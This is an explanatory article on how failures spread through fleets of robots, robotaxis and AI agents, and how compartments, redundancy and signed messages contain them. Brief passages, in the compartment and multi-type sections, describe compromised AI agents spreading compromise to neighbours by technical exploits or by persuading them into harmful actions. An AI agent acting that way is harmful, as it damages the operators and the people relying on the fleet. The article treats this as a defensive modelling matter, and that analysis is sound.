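# How failures spread through networks of autonomous machines, and how compartments contain them

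## What does it mean for a failure to spread between machines?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts without a person directing each step. Examples include robotaxis, drones, warehouse robots, humanoid robots, and AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Companies usually run these machines in fleets, meaning many machines of the same kind under one operator or maker. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, reported a fleet of 3,000 cars in its February post *Advice, not control* (2026). By October the fleet had reached roughly 4,000, according to a press report relayed in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

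The members of a fleet depend on one another and on things they share. Drones that fly together broadcast their positions, and AI agents send each other text and files. Physical space also links machines that exchange no messages, because a robot that stops in a narrow aisle blocks whatever is behind it. In a larger example from *Applications of Dependable Computing Concepts to National Infrastructure Systems* (Velykienė, 2013), an explosion at a power plant damages a nearby transport link. Central servers send jobs and maps to the whole fleet, and manufacturers send the same software update to every machine.

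Remote human assistants are also a shared link between machines. Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. They answer requests the cars send when the software has low confidence in how to proceed. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by US Senator Edward J. Markey's staff on seven American operators, found that all seven use remote assistants and refused to disclose how often the assistants step in. Without that figure, outsiders cannot work out how many simultaneous requests would overwhelm a support desk.

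### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who work on dependable computers separate three things that everyday speech runs together. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a paper of 2004, define a failure as the event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, whether investigators have established it or only suppose it. (Where the difference between the cause and the wrong state does not matter, engineers often let "fault" cover both.)

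Suppose a programmer makes a mistake in the code that a delivery robot uses to calculate its position from its wheel movements. The mistake is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as the wheels grip. When the wheels spin on wet cobbles, the code calculates a position that is ten metres off, and the robot now contains an error. If a satellite fix overwrites the wrong position a moment later, the error has no further effect. If the robot reaches its destination first, the error causes a failure, because the robot leaves the parcel at the wrong door.

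Failures also differ in how easily other machines notice them. A robot that falls silent is easy to detect, but one that reports to one neighbour that a crossing is clear and to another that it is closed is much harder, because each neighbour receives a plausible message. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, in which a member of the network sends wrong or contradictory information to others, by accident or design.

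A failure can spread from one system to another when the first system's service is the second's input. Avižienis and colleagues describe an error inside system A that reaches the point where A serves B. A's service becomes incorrect, and A's failure is then an external fault for B, which may cause an error in B and eventually make B fail. Velykienė adds a variant in which A's failure activates a dormant fault that B already had. In both cases, engineers can stop the spread by correcting A before the error gets out or by making B tolerate bad input.

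Both works count people as systems in this sense. Citing a federal investigation, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes a recent case in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. In these terms, the assistant's failure became an external fault for the car. Waymo states that its cars can reject such advice, but this car followed it.

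Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and they measure system A's trust in system B by how little A can do to tolerate B's failures. By that measure, a robot that copies its neighbour's map without checking it trusts the neighbour completely, even if no designer decided that it should.

### Three routes through a fleet of 100 robots

A hypothetical fleet of 100 delivery robots makes it easier to compare the routes by which failures spread. The robots work in one city, come from one maker and run the same software. A dispatch server divides the parcels equally among the working robots, and robots that pass in the street exchange map corrections by radio. In the busiest hour, the fleet carries 900 parcels, nine per robot. The weakest robot can carry ten an hour before its battery gives out, the strongest can carry fourteen, and the others' limits are spread evenly in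 between.

Contagion is spread in which an affected machine passes a fault, false message or malicious code to another over a link. For example, a damaged sensor in one robot might produce a map correction that marks every pavement in the city as closed. A robot that accepts the correction stops moving but keeps transmitting it. If each newly affected robot reaches two unaffected ones within ten minutes and none after that, 3 robots have stopped after ten minutes, 7 after twenty and 15 after thirty. (Real spread slows towards the end, as more transmissions reach robots that are already affected.) Robots stop in the order the correction reaches them over the links, so an investigator could use the radio logs to work out which robot passed it to which. A robot that rejects corrections it cannot confirm keeps working.

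In an overload cascade, a failed part's work shifts to others, which then fail because they carry too much. No false message needs to pass between them. Suppose ordinary breakdowns take out ten robots at the busiest hour. The remaining 90 carry ten parcels each, and the fleet keeps working. An eleventh breakdown leaves 89 robots with 10.1 parcels each, which is more than the two weakest can manage. When those two fail, the load rises to 10.3, and about five more fail. The weakest robots fail first, wherever they are, so the next to fail may be across the city from the last. The server could have prevented the collapse by turning away ten parcels an hour at the start. But a fleet that runs comfortably at nine parcels per robot gives little warning of what happens at 10.1, and Avižienis and colleagues class conditions that appear only above a certain load among the "elusive" faults, which engineers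 cannot systematically reproduce.

In a common-cause failure, several machines fail together because they share a flaw or depend on the same thing, with nothing passing between them. For example, if the maker installs an update overnight that mishandles the date, all 100 robots might stop at nine the next morning. If only 60 had received the update, only 60 would have stopped. A power cut at the dispatch server could have the same effect. The server's failure would be an external fault for every robot, as in the chain described earlier, but for the fleet it is a common cause because no robot helped stop another.

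Counting the stopped robots every ten minutes brings out the difference in pace.

| Minutes | Contagion | Overload cascade | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 | 13 | 100 |
| 20 | 7 | 18 | 100 |
| 30 | 15 | 32 | 100 |
| 40 | 31 | 82 | 100 |
| 50 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the overload column, each round of battery failures is assumed to take ten minutes. An operator who notices the false map correction after twenty minutes and switches off the radios loses 7 robots, but the faulty update leaves no time to intervene.

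Common causes also make machines much more likely to fail together than they would be if they failed independently. If each robot had one chance in 100 of stopping on a given day, independently of the others, the chance of all 100 stopping on the same day would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰. If they all install the same update, that chance is at least as high as the chance that one serious mistake gets through testing. Spare robots of the same model would not help, because they contain the same mistake. Avižienis and colleagues point out that identical backup computers protect against hardware parts that wear out independently, but that a repeatable design fault calls for separate designs.

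The routes can also combine. If the false map correction started at the busiest hour, it would stop 15 robots within half an hour, five more than the fleet can spare. Overload would then begin to stop robots that had rejected the correction.

### How an attack differs from an accident

Avižienis and colleagues define an attack as a malicious external fault. Like an accidental external fault, it usually needs a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. Attacks and accidents can therefore follow the same routes and cause similar errors, but an attacker chooses the time and targets the weakest link.

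In the invented fleet, an attacker's choice of time and target matters a great deal. During a quiet hour with 300 parcels to deliver, 70 robots could break down before the other 30 reached their limit of ten parcels each. At the busiest hour, only ten could. Accidents happen at all hours, and most would occur when the fleet has spare capacity, but an attacker can wait for the peak. An attacker can also target the dispatch server instead of individual robots.

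In *A network perspective on assessing system architectures*, Potts, Sartor and colleagues (2020) studied two real designs, one for military communications and one for search and rescue. They drew each design as a diagram of points and links, then deleted points either at random or by choosing targets. Both designs were fairly robust to random deletions and more vulnerable to targeted ones. The researchers tested diagrams rather than running equipment, and they caution that it is still poorly understood how failure passes between very different kinds of parts, such as a service and a piece of software.

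### What a machine does when it cannot go on

A machine's fallback state is what it does when it cannot continue normally, such as stopping in its lane. Stopping is nearly always good enough for a warehouse robot, because it only blocks an aisle until somebody fetches it. The problem is harder on a road. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that a car which cannot reach its remote staff in time goes to a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over. The office points out in its report that this assumes the car can get off the road without remote help.

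Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-halt if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts, and fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A car that reliably stops where it is counts as fail-halt, but it is fail-safe only where a stationary car does little harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026) reports that when more than 100 robotaxis halted in Wuhan, some passengers were afraid to get out because their car stood in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the halt to a rule that stopped the cars in place when they lost contact with their cloud servers. This is not an official finding, but if it is right, the cars did what their designers had specified. The commentary also reports that a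 draft national standard would require cars to use their on-board systems to handle a lost connection.

A drone falls if it cuts its motors in the air, so it has to land, fly home or, if its design allows, hover. All three use battery charge that it may not have.

Designers tend to choose a fallback state with one machine in mind, but a whole fleet may enter it at once. Suppose all 3,000 cars in a fleet stopped together and each needed two minutes of help from one of 70 assistants. The last car would wait almost an hour and a half. A fallback that works well for a single stranded car would itself have overloaded the assistants.

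### Compartments and blast radius

A compartment is a part of a network separated so that a failure inside it cannot easily affect the rest. The blast radius of a failure is the set of machines or services it can affect. Engineers can build compartments in many ways, but a boundary helps only if it blocks the route by which the failure spreads, so each route needs a different remedy.

Suppose the operator splits the 100 robots into four districts of 25 and lets no map correction cross from one to another. The blast radius of the false correction falls from 100 robots to 25, and a check on incoming corrections could reduce it further. If each district must deliver its own 225 parcels, the division also keeps an overload collapse local, but makes one easier to start. Three breakdowns in one district are enough, whereas the undivided fleet could absorb ten. The operator can address this with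 spare capacity or a server that may refuse work. None of these measures stops the faulty update, because every district receives it from the same source. To contain it, the maker needs robots that run different software, or a delay between districts. Installing the update in one district and waiting a day before the next would have confined the date mistake to 25 robots.

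## When does a local failure become a network-wide one?

In the hypothetical fleet of 100 robots, each robot that accepted the false map correction passed it to two others, and the whole fleet stopped within an hour. If each robot had passed it to only one other, and only half the time, the correction would usually have died out after one or two robots had stopped. The two cases differ in their branching ratio, β, the average number of further machines that one affected machine affects. Contagion has a sharp threshold at β = 1. Overload cascades and collapses that pass between two dependent networks also have tipping points, but these depend on other things, such as spare capacity.

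### Deriving the contagion threshold

Suppose every pair of machines in a fleet of 1,000 has the same small chance of sharing a link, so that each machine has c links on average. This network is an Erdős–Rényi random graph. One machine develops a fault, and each link transmits it with probability q.

Each affected machine, including the first, passes the fault to β = cq others on average, as long as most of the fleet is still unaffected. A machine that catches the fault over a link has one fewer link to pass it along, but the fault also tends to reach machines with more links, and in this kind of network the two effects cancel exactly.

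The expected size of the outbreak is the first machine, plus the β machines it affects, plus the β² machines those affect, and so on. If β is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − β). With ten links per machine and an 8% chance of transmission per link, β is 0.8 and the average outbreak is five machines. The formula does not depend on fleet size, so the average would still be about five in a fleet of 10,000.

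If β is above 1, the sum grows without limit, and the outbreak soon runs into machines that already have the fault. A different calculation gives its final size. Let S be the share of the fleet that a large outbreak eventually affects, and consider any one machine. Another machine passes it the fault only if the two share a link (probability c/1,000), the link transmits (q) and the other machine has the fault (S). Multiplied together, these come to βS/1,000. The chance of escaping all the other machines is therefore about (1 − βS/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is very close to exp(−βS), where exp is the exponential function. The share that escapes is also 1 − S, so

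S = 1 − exp(−βS).

S = 0 always solves this equation. The right-hand side has slope β at S = 0 and flattens as S increases. If β is 1 or less, the right-hand side stays below S for all positive S, so zero is the only solution. If β is above 1, there is exactly one other solution, and it gives the size of a large outbreak. With ten links and a 15% chance of transmission, β is 1.5 and S is 0.583. Nearly doubling the chance of transmission raises the outbreak from 5 machines to 583.

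| β | Outbreak among 1,000 machines |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 on average |
| 0.8 | 5 on average |
| 0.9 | 10 on average |
| 1.1 | 176 if it takes off |
| 1.2 | 314 if it takes off |
| 1.5 | 583 if it takes off |
| 2.0 | 797 if it takes off |

Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (2002), derived these results for a much wider class of networks. He kept only the links that would transmit, so an outbreak is everything connected to the first case through those links. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* (2006) rechecked the method and obtained the same threshold, the same average outbreak below it and the same final size above it. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers, apply the result to fleets of AI agents in a preliminary monograph, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). In their simulations of 4,000 agents, the size of large outbreaks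 differed from the formula's prediction by 0.5 percentage points on average. This agreement confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real fleets resemble random graphs, and the researchers describe their numbers as illustrative.

A fault does not always spread widely when β is above 1, because the first few machines may happen not to pass it on. Newman shows that S is also the chance of a large outbreak. At β = 1.5, about 42% of faults die out early. Three in a row would die out about 7% of the time, so an operator who has seen three small incidents cannot safely conclude that β is below 1.

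### What four compartments change

Suppose the operator divides the 1,000 machines into four sealed compartments of 250. About three quarters of each machine's links lead to machines in other compartments. If the operator cuts those links without replacing them, each machine keeps 2.5 links on average. The branching ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.375, and the average outbreak is 1.6 machines.

But the machines may form new links inside their compartments. Delivery robots that exchange map corrections with whichever robots they pass would still meet other robots, but from a smaller group. If each machine again has ten links, β is still 1.5, and a large outbreak affects 58% of one compartment, or about 146 machines. That is far fewer than 583, but about 90 times the number affected when the cut links are not replaced. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) raises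 the same issue for AI agents, where changing the network layout also changes the volume of communication unless the designer holds it fixed.

Nagaraj and Lee assume that the links re-form. Their theorem limits an outbreak from a single starting point to S/m of the fleet, where m is the number of compartments. At β = 2, their simulated outbreaks fell from 80% of the fleet without compartments to 20% with four compartments and 5% with sixteen.

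They add that dividing the fleet does not reduce the damage from an attacker who can start an outbreak in every compartment. In the example, four outbreaks of 146 machines add up to the original 583, allowing for rounding. Contagion can also cross a boundary that blocks only one kind of link. A compromised AI agent might exploit a technical weakness in its neighbours or persuade them to carry out a harmful action. If an agent compromised by either route can spread the failure by both, the branching ratios add up. A technical ratio of 0.8 and a persuasion ratio of 0.4 would each be too low to cause a large outbreak alone, but together they make 1.2, and a large outbreak would affect 31% of the fleet. Nagaraj and Lee state that this result depends on agents spreading the failure by both routes. If an agent that has only been persuaded can pass on only the persuasion, the larger ratio decides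 the outcome, and 0.8 would stay below the threshold.

### Hubs lower the threshold

An average of ten links per machine can describe very different fleets. If 980 of the 1,000 machines have 8 links each and the other 20 are hubs with 108 each, the average is still ten. But a fault that crosses a link is 13.5 times as likely to reach a given hub as a given ordinary machine, and the hub can then pass it along 107 other links.

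Newman's general formula takes this into account. If k is the number of links a machine has, the branching ratio β is q times the average of k(k − 1), divided by the average of k. For the fleet with hubs, this is 28.6q. An 8% chance of transmission, which gave a harmless β of 0.8 before, now gives 2.3, and the threshold has fallen from a 10% chance per link to 3.5%. The operator can repair the fleet by making only the 20 hubs immune to the fault, which lowers β to about 0.44.

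Newman tested the effect of unequal links on simulated networks of 100,000 nodes (members). For one network, his formula gave a threshold transmission chance of 0.329, and the simulations gave 0.32. A calculation that ignored the network and used only the average number of transmissions gave 0.558. Under that calculation, faults with a transmission chance between 0.329 and 0.558 would have seemed safe, even though they could cause an epidemic.

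Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), studied networks in which most nodes have few links but a small number have very many. In these scale-free networks, the average of k² grows without bound as the network grows, so the threshold falls to zero. Their model differs from Newman's in that a cured machine can catch the infection again. They ran it on networks of up to 8.5 million nodes and found that the infection persisted at any rate of spread, however low, if the network was large enough.

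But an infection can persist without being widespread. In their model, if the infection crosses each link at a twentieth of the rate at which infected machines are cured, only about one machine in 400 is infected at any time. The researchers compared this with records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Viruses of two common types had a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months, although anti-virus software was usually available within days or weeks, and they affected only a tiny fraction of computers. The low but persistent infection in the model fits these records, whereas an ordinary threshold model would fit only if every virus happened to be just above the threshold.

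*Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* reports that the epidemic threshold also vanishes in models without reinfection. A real fleet has a finite number of machines, so its threshold may be very low but cannot be zero. *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* reports that networks without extreme hubs keep the usual threshold. The 2007 survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* cites a scale-free model in which immunising 20% of the hubs was enough to prevent a virus from spreading.

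Another remedy is to limit how much a hub can transmit. Newman considers a network in which a node's chance of transmitting over each link is inversely proportional to its number of links. A hub with 108 links then affects no more machines on average than a machine with 8, and he shows that an epidemic is impossible in such a network.

### Overload depends on spare capacity and on which part fails

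*Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) models a network in which every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path. A node's load is the number of shortest paths that run through it. Its capacity is (1 + α) times its normal load, so a node with spare capacity α = 0.2 can carry 20% more than usual. When a node fails, its traffic moves to other paths, and an overload cascade begins if this pushes any other node's load above its capacity.

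Whether a local failure spreads can depend on which part fails first. Suppose a warehouse has two halls connected by a main corridor that carries 500 robot trips an hour and a side corridor that carries 50, and each can carry 20% more. If the side corridor closes, the main one takes all 550 trips, which is within its capacity of 600. If the main corridor closes, the side one has to take 550 trips with a capacity of 60, so it fails too and robots can no longer travel between the halls.

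Motter and Lai found the same contrast in simulated scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes. With 20% spare capacity, removing one node with a very high load shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, removing such a node shrank the largest connected part by more than 20%. Removing a random node usually left the network almost whole, because most nodes carry little load. Networks in which every node had exactly three links did not collapse in either case, even with only 5% spare capacity.

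They repeated the test on maps of two real networks. On a map of the Internet with 6,474 nodes, losing one important node could disconnect more than 20% of the network at spare capacities of up to 40%. On a map of the power grid of the western United States, removing a node with a high load more than halved the largest connected part, even at double capacity. Removing the node with the most links had no such effect. An engineer who protects the nodes with the most links may therefore miss those with the highest load.

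*Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applied the model to links instead of nodes and found that a failed link can also cause overloads far away, so a crew that checks only the area around a breakdown could miss them. The model is harsher than a well-run network because no traffic is turned away, nothing is repaired, and traffic always takes the shortest path, however crowded. Its results are best used to compare network designs, not to forecast how many machines would fail.

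### When a machine waits for several neighbours

In the contagion model, one failed neighbour can be enough to make a machine fail, however many healthy neighbours it has. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, instead studied nodes that respond to the share of their neighbours that have already changed. In the version described in Newman's review *The structure and function of complex networks* (2003), a node fails once a fraction φ of its neighbours have failed.

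Suppose a robot marks a street as closed once 30% of its neighbours have done so. One mistaken neighbour is enough to mislead a robot with three neighbours, but a robot with four needs two and a robot with ten needs three. Watts calls a node vulnerable if one failed neighbour is enough to make it fail. This happens when the threshold φ, here 30%, is less than 1/k, where k is the node's number of neighbours. At the start of a cascade, hardly any node has more than one failed neighbour, so the failure can only spread through vulnerable nodes. It becomes global if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that extends across the network.

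Extra links therefore connect the vulnerable nodes to one another but also make each node harder to topple. Whitney's *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* describes the resulting range in which cascades can spread. Below about one link per node, the network is split into disconnected pieces, so a cascade cannot travel far. Above an upper limit that depends on φ, nodes have too many stable neighbours to change. According to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), in a network whose nodes have similar numbers of links, contagion spreads widely if the strength of transmission is above one divided by the average number of links, whereas a Watts cascade is possible if φ is below that same value.

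Hubs, the most connected nodes, are the most exposed in the contagion model, but *Single-Seed Cascades on Clustered Networks* (2015) reports that in a threshold model they are the hardest to topple if everything else is equal. An operator who adds links to a fleet therefore needs to know which rule the machines follow. If robots copy any neighbour, each new link raises β, but if they wait for 30% of their neighbours, enough links would prevent the cascade.

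In a network of ordinary size, a single failure can occasionally spread to the whole network even beyond the upper limit. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) found this in simulations of networks of 10,000 nodes, in the region where Watts's theory predicts no global cascades. Failures there can jump from one vulnerable cluster to another, which the theory for infinitely large networks does not account for.

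### Two networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which each node relies on a partner in the other, using the example of a power grid and the communication network that controls it. A robot fleet could have the same mutual dependence if its charging stations are controlled through radio relays and the relays draw their electricity from the stations. In the model, a node works only if its partner works and the node itself remains connected to the main body of its own network.

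Suppose there are 1,000 station-relay pairs, each network has four links per node on average, and 450 pairs fail at random. Some of the surviving stations are cut off from the main body of their network and stop working, which leaves 464. Their relays then lose power. Because the relays are connected along different routes from the stations, their network breaks up in different places, leaving 349 working pairs. That cuts off more stations. By the researchers' equations, the number of working pairs then falls to 278, 209, 114 and finally zero. If the stations had not depended on the relays, 464 would have kept working.

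A single random network with four links per node keeps a connected core until it has lost 75% of its nodes. The interdependent pair collapses after losing about 39%. In terms of links, a single network needs more than one per node on average to have a core at all, and two interdependent networks need more than 2.4554. (The paper's abstract prints 2.445, but the derivation gives the higher value.)

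The two interdependent networks also fail with less warning. A single network's core shrinks gradually to nothing as more nodes fail. In the interdependent networks, about 314 of the 1,000 node pairs still work just before the tipping point, and none do just past it. The tipping point is less sharp in networks of limited size, where the same number of initial losses may destroy one network but not another.

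A single network survives random failures better when some nodes have many more links than others, because these hubs hold it together and random failures seldom hit them. Buldyrev and colleagues found the opposite for networks that depend on each other. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in another, and it fails when that node is cut off. Among networks with the same average number of links, the more unequal ones collapsed after fewer initial failures.

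The assumption that every node depends completely on one partner is a strong one. A charging station with a manual mode, or a relay with a battery, would stop the failure from spreading at that point. An article quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Insecurity of Networks* (2012) reports that Shlomo Havlin, who co-wrote the paper, and his colleagues studied a blackout in Italy and found that making just four communications servers independent could have protected the system.

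### What random-graph models leave out

Geography is the most obvious omission for machines that move. A delivery robot mostly meets robots that work nearby, and its neighbours meet one another, so a false correction often reaches robots that already have it. *Epidemics and percolation in small-world networks* studied networks made of local links plus a few long-range shortcuts, and found that the threshold for a network-wide outbreak depends on the number of shortcuts. A van that moves robots between districts could be a shortcut, and so could a server that relays their messages.

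Repair can enter the contagion formula through q, the chance that a link transmits the failure. In Newman's model, q is 1 − exp(−rτ), where r is the rate at which the link transmits and τ is how long the affected machine remains a source. In a fleet with ten links per machine and a rate of 2% a minute, β is about 1.5 if repair takes eight minutes and about 0.8 if it takes four, so the threshold of 1 lies between the two. But this treats the repair time as fixed. When the same few people must attend to every machine, as Waymo's remote assistants might, the wait grows with the outbreak, and a β that began below 1 could rise above it.

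Machines of different kinds need a table of branching ratios instead of a single one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sets out such a table for networked AI agents and more isolated ones. Suppose a compromised networked agent compromises 0.9 other networked agents and 0.5 isolated ones on average, while a compromised isolated agent compromises 0.4 networked agents and 0.1 isolated ones. Neither kind could sustain an outbreak among its own members. Together they can, because the compromise also travels from one kind to the other and back. The growth per round settles at 1.1, a number that mathematicians call the spectral radius of the table. If the operator reduces only the 0.4 to 0.1, it falls to 0.96 and the outbreak dies out. (These numbers are invented, and the paper's own are also synthetic. No field measurements stand behind either.)

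None of these models covers common-cause failures, for which Nagaraj and Lee prove a separate theorem. The basic versions also leave out attackers who learn. In the contagion model, q stays the same throughout the outbreak, but an attacker whose first attempt fails can try another method. Nagaraj and Lee let an attacker choose the quantities that chance decides in an accident. An operator who estimates β from accidental faults may therefore get a figure well below 1 for a fleet in which a deliberate attack would spread.

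## What happens to a group when one robot or vehicle goes wrong?

The contagion model sorts machines into affected and unaffected, which is too coarse for a line of cars, where every car responds to a slowdown ahead and what matters is how strongly. The model also leaves out groups that have to work together, where one faulty member can spoil the joint result without making any other member faulty. Researchers have studied both cases on real cars and small laboratory robots, and have worked out how many faulty members a group can tolerate.

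### A slowdown in a line of cars

Suppose the first car in a line briefly slows by 5 km/h. The second car reacts late, so the gap shrinks before it brakes, and it may have to go slower than the first car did to restore the gap. If each car slows by 1.1 times as much as the car ahead, the twentieth follower slows by 5 × 1.1²⁰, or about 34 km/h. If the factor is 0.9, it slows by only about 0.6 km/h. Engineers call a line string stable if it damps disturbances and string unstable if it can amplify them. Like β, this factor has a threshold at 1, but it multiplies the size of a disturbance rather than the number of affected machines.

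Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a car at a set speed and slows it when the gap to the car ahead gets too short. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested it on seven 2018 models from two manufacturers, over more than 1,200 miles. In each test, a lead car drove a planned pattern of speeds and the test car followed under ACC. The researchers could not see the control software, so they fitted a simple model to the recorded speeds:

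acceleration = k₁ × (gap − η − T × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

Here η is the gap at a standstill and T is the target time gap. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to errors in the gap and to differences in speed, respectively. The fitted version also includes a sensor delay of up to a second.

When the car ahead speeds up and slows down in a regular rhythm, the model gives the ratio of the follower's speed swings to the leader's. Without the delay, this ratio stays at or below 1 for every rhythm only if k₁T² + 2k₂T is at least 2. With the values fitted to the seven cars at their shortest and longest gap settings, the sum is between 0.30 and 0.89. The delay makes the condition harder to meet. Gunter and colleagues included the delay in their analysis and found all seven cars string unstable at both settings.

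They then put seven identical cars, all at the shortest gap setting, behind a computer-controlled lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead. The 6 mph drop in speed grew to 25 mph, by a factor of about 1.23 per car, and the last car became too slow for its ACC to operate and returned control to the driver. The fitted model had predicted that this car would slow only to a little under 34 mph, so it understated the instability.

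Not every slowdown grows, because the gain depends on how quickly the speed changes. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that even a string-unstable line of moderate length can damp some disturbances. The seven-model study did not compare ACC with human drivers, who cause the same kind of traffic jam, so ACC might still be an improvement. Manufacturers may also have changed their controllers since 2018.

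Other road tests had similar results. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reviews one from 2021, in which two ACC cars followed a human driver and amplified the changes in speed. In another, three ACC cars drove between two human drivers, and the ACC worsened both stability and energy use. A platoon of seven cars covered almost 500 km of public road but had trouble staying together because other drivers kept cutting in. Long lines of identical cars are therefore probably rarer in ordinary traffic than in experiments.

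Designers can make a line more stable by choosing longer time gaps and better-tuned controllers, or by letting cars receive data by radio from further ahead. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) tests the radio approach in a platoon of four vehicles, where a follower uses data from the two vehicles ahead of it. Because the follower adds the two inputs together, the gain for each must be at most one half, and the paper reports that its controller met this condition. This result rests mainly on calculation, because three followers are too few for a convincing road test. Even with a gain of 1.05, a dip would be only 16% deeper by the third follower. The radio link also creates a new way for false data to enter the line.

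### A stranded robot that still signals

In a robot swarm, each robot follows simple rules and reacts only to what is near it. Researchers often assume that swarms are robust because no single robot is essential. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) tested this assumption in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* by having ten e-pucks (small wheeled laboratory robots) move together to an infrared beacon.

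Each robot in this swarm can sense whether the beacon's light reaches it or another robot is in the way, but not which direction the beacon is in. It flashes its own infrared light and steers away from neighbours that come too close. If it has not had to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards the other robots' flashes. Robots in the beacon's light keep slightly more distance from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference moves the whole group towards the beacon. The method needs at least five working robots.

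A robot that loses all power stops flashing, so the others treat it as an obstacle and drive around it. A robot whose motors fail while its electronics keep working causes much more trouble. It still flashes, so the healthy robots keep turning back towards it, which holds the group in place. Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear and averaged the times over ten runs for each case.

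| Failure | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Baseline, if the failure did not slow the swarm | 328 seconds |
| One robot, completely | 387 seconds |
| Two robots, completely | 453 seconds |
| One robot, motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 seconds (the swarm reached the beacon in 6 of 10 runs) |

In the six successful runs with two motor failures, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones. The times varied a lot from run to run, but the gap between 387 and 879 seconds is large. A fallback state might close most of it. If a robot could detect that its motors had failed, it could switch off its own light, which would turn the worse failure into the milder one.

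Adding robots to a swarm does not necessarily help it cope with failures. A larger swarm is wider and moves more slowly, so it takes longer to get clear of a stranded robot. Bjerknes and Winfield calculate that this takes about 88 seconds for each robot in the swarm. Failures are also more frequent in a larger swarm. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, a swarm of N robots will have an average of about N²/328 further failures while it is getting clear. Based on their trials, the researchers assume that a swarm can cope if no more than a tenth of its robots have failed. A swarm of 20 can therefore tolerate two failures and would average 1.2 in that time, while a swarm of 40 can tolerate four but would average 4.9.

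In the full calculation, the chance that the swarm keeps working is about 90% with 20 robots but only 50% with 40. If the robots last 24 hours on average instead of eight, a swarm of 70 has a 90% chance.

These figures are extrapolated from trials with ten robots, on the assumption that every failure is of the worst kind, and they apply only to tasks that need teamwork. In the hypothetical delivery fleet, each robot carries its own parcels, so a spare robot does add capacity. Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need an active way to deal with failed members, which they compare to an immune response. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes resolving faults before they hinder the swarm, since many develop gradually. It reports that this worked at least as well as reacting afterwards in almost all the cases tested.

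### Agreement when messages contradict each other

Unlike the stranded robot, which sends the same misleading signal to all its neighbours, a robot with a Byzantine fault can send them different messages, perhaps because a circuit is damaged or malicious code has taken it over. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how large a group must be to reach agreement despite such faults. They used the example of generals with traitors among them, but three robots at a crossing illustrate the same problem.

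Suppose robot A sends an order, "go" or "wait", to robots B and C, which then tell each other what they received. All the working recipients must act on the same order, and if A is working, it must be the order A sent. B receives "go" from A, but C reports that it received "wait". Either C is faulty and misreported the order, or A is faulty and sent two different ones. B can't tell which, because it gets the same messages in both cases. Since A may be working, B has to go. By the same reasoning, C has to follow whatever order it received from A. If A is the faulty one, B goes while C waits, even though both are working and must act on the same order.

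A fourth robot solves the problem. A sends its order to B, C and D, and each of them passes what it received to the other two. Each then acts on the majority of the three values it holds. If D is faulty, B holds "go" from A, "go" from C and an arbitrary value from D, so the majority is still "go". If A is faulty, it may have sent different orders, but B, C and D all hold the same three values after the exchange and make the same choice.

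In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f faulty ones. Lamport and colleagues prove this from the fact that three robots cannot cope with one faulty robot among them. If 3f robots could cope with f faulty ones, three robots could each simulate a third of that group and so cope with one faulty robot. They also show that the bound is the same if the members only have to agree approximately, for example by acting within ten minutes of one another.

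By this bound, a fleet of 100 robots could tolerate 33 faulty ones. But each additional faulty robot requires more rounds of relaying, and the number of messages rises steeply. Sending a single order takes 9 messages with four robots and one fault, 156 with seven robots and two faults, and 3,609 with ten robots and three faults. The procedure also assumes that every message arrives, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that the recipient can detect a missing message. Radio links between moving robots may not meet these conditions.

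The bound applies to unsigned messages. If each robot signs its messages with a signature no other robot can forge, agreement is possible with any number of faulty members. In the example, C could no longer invent an order from A, and if A had signed two different orders, B and C could show them to each other.

### Averaging without the extremes

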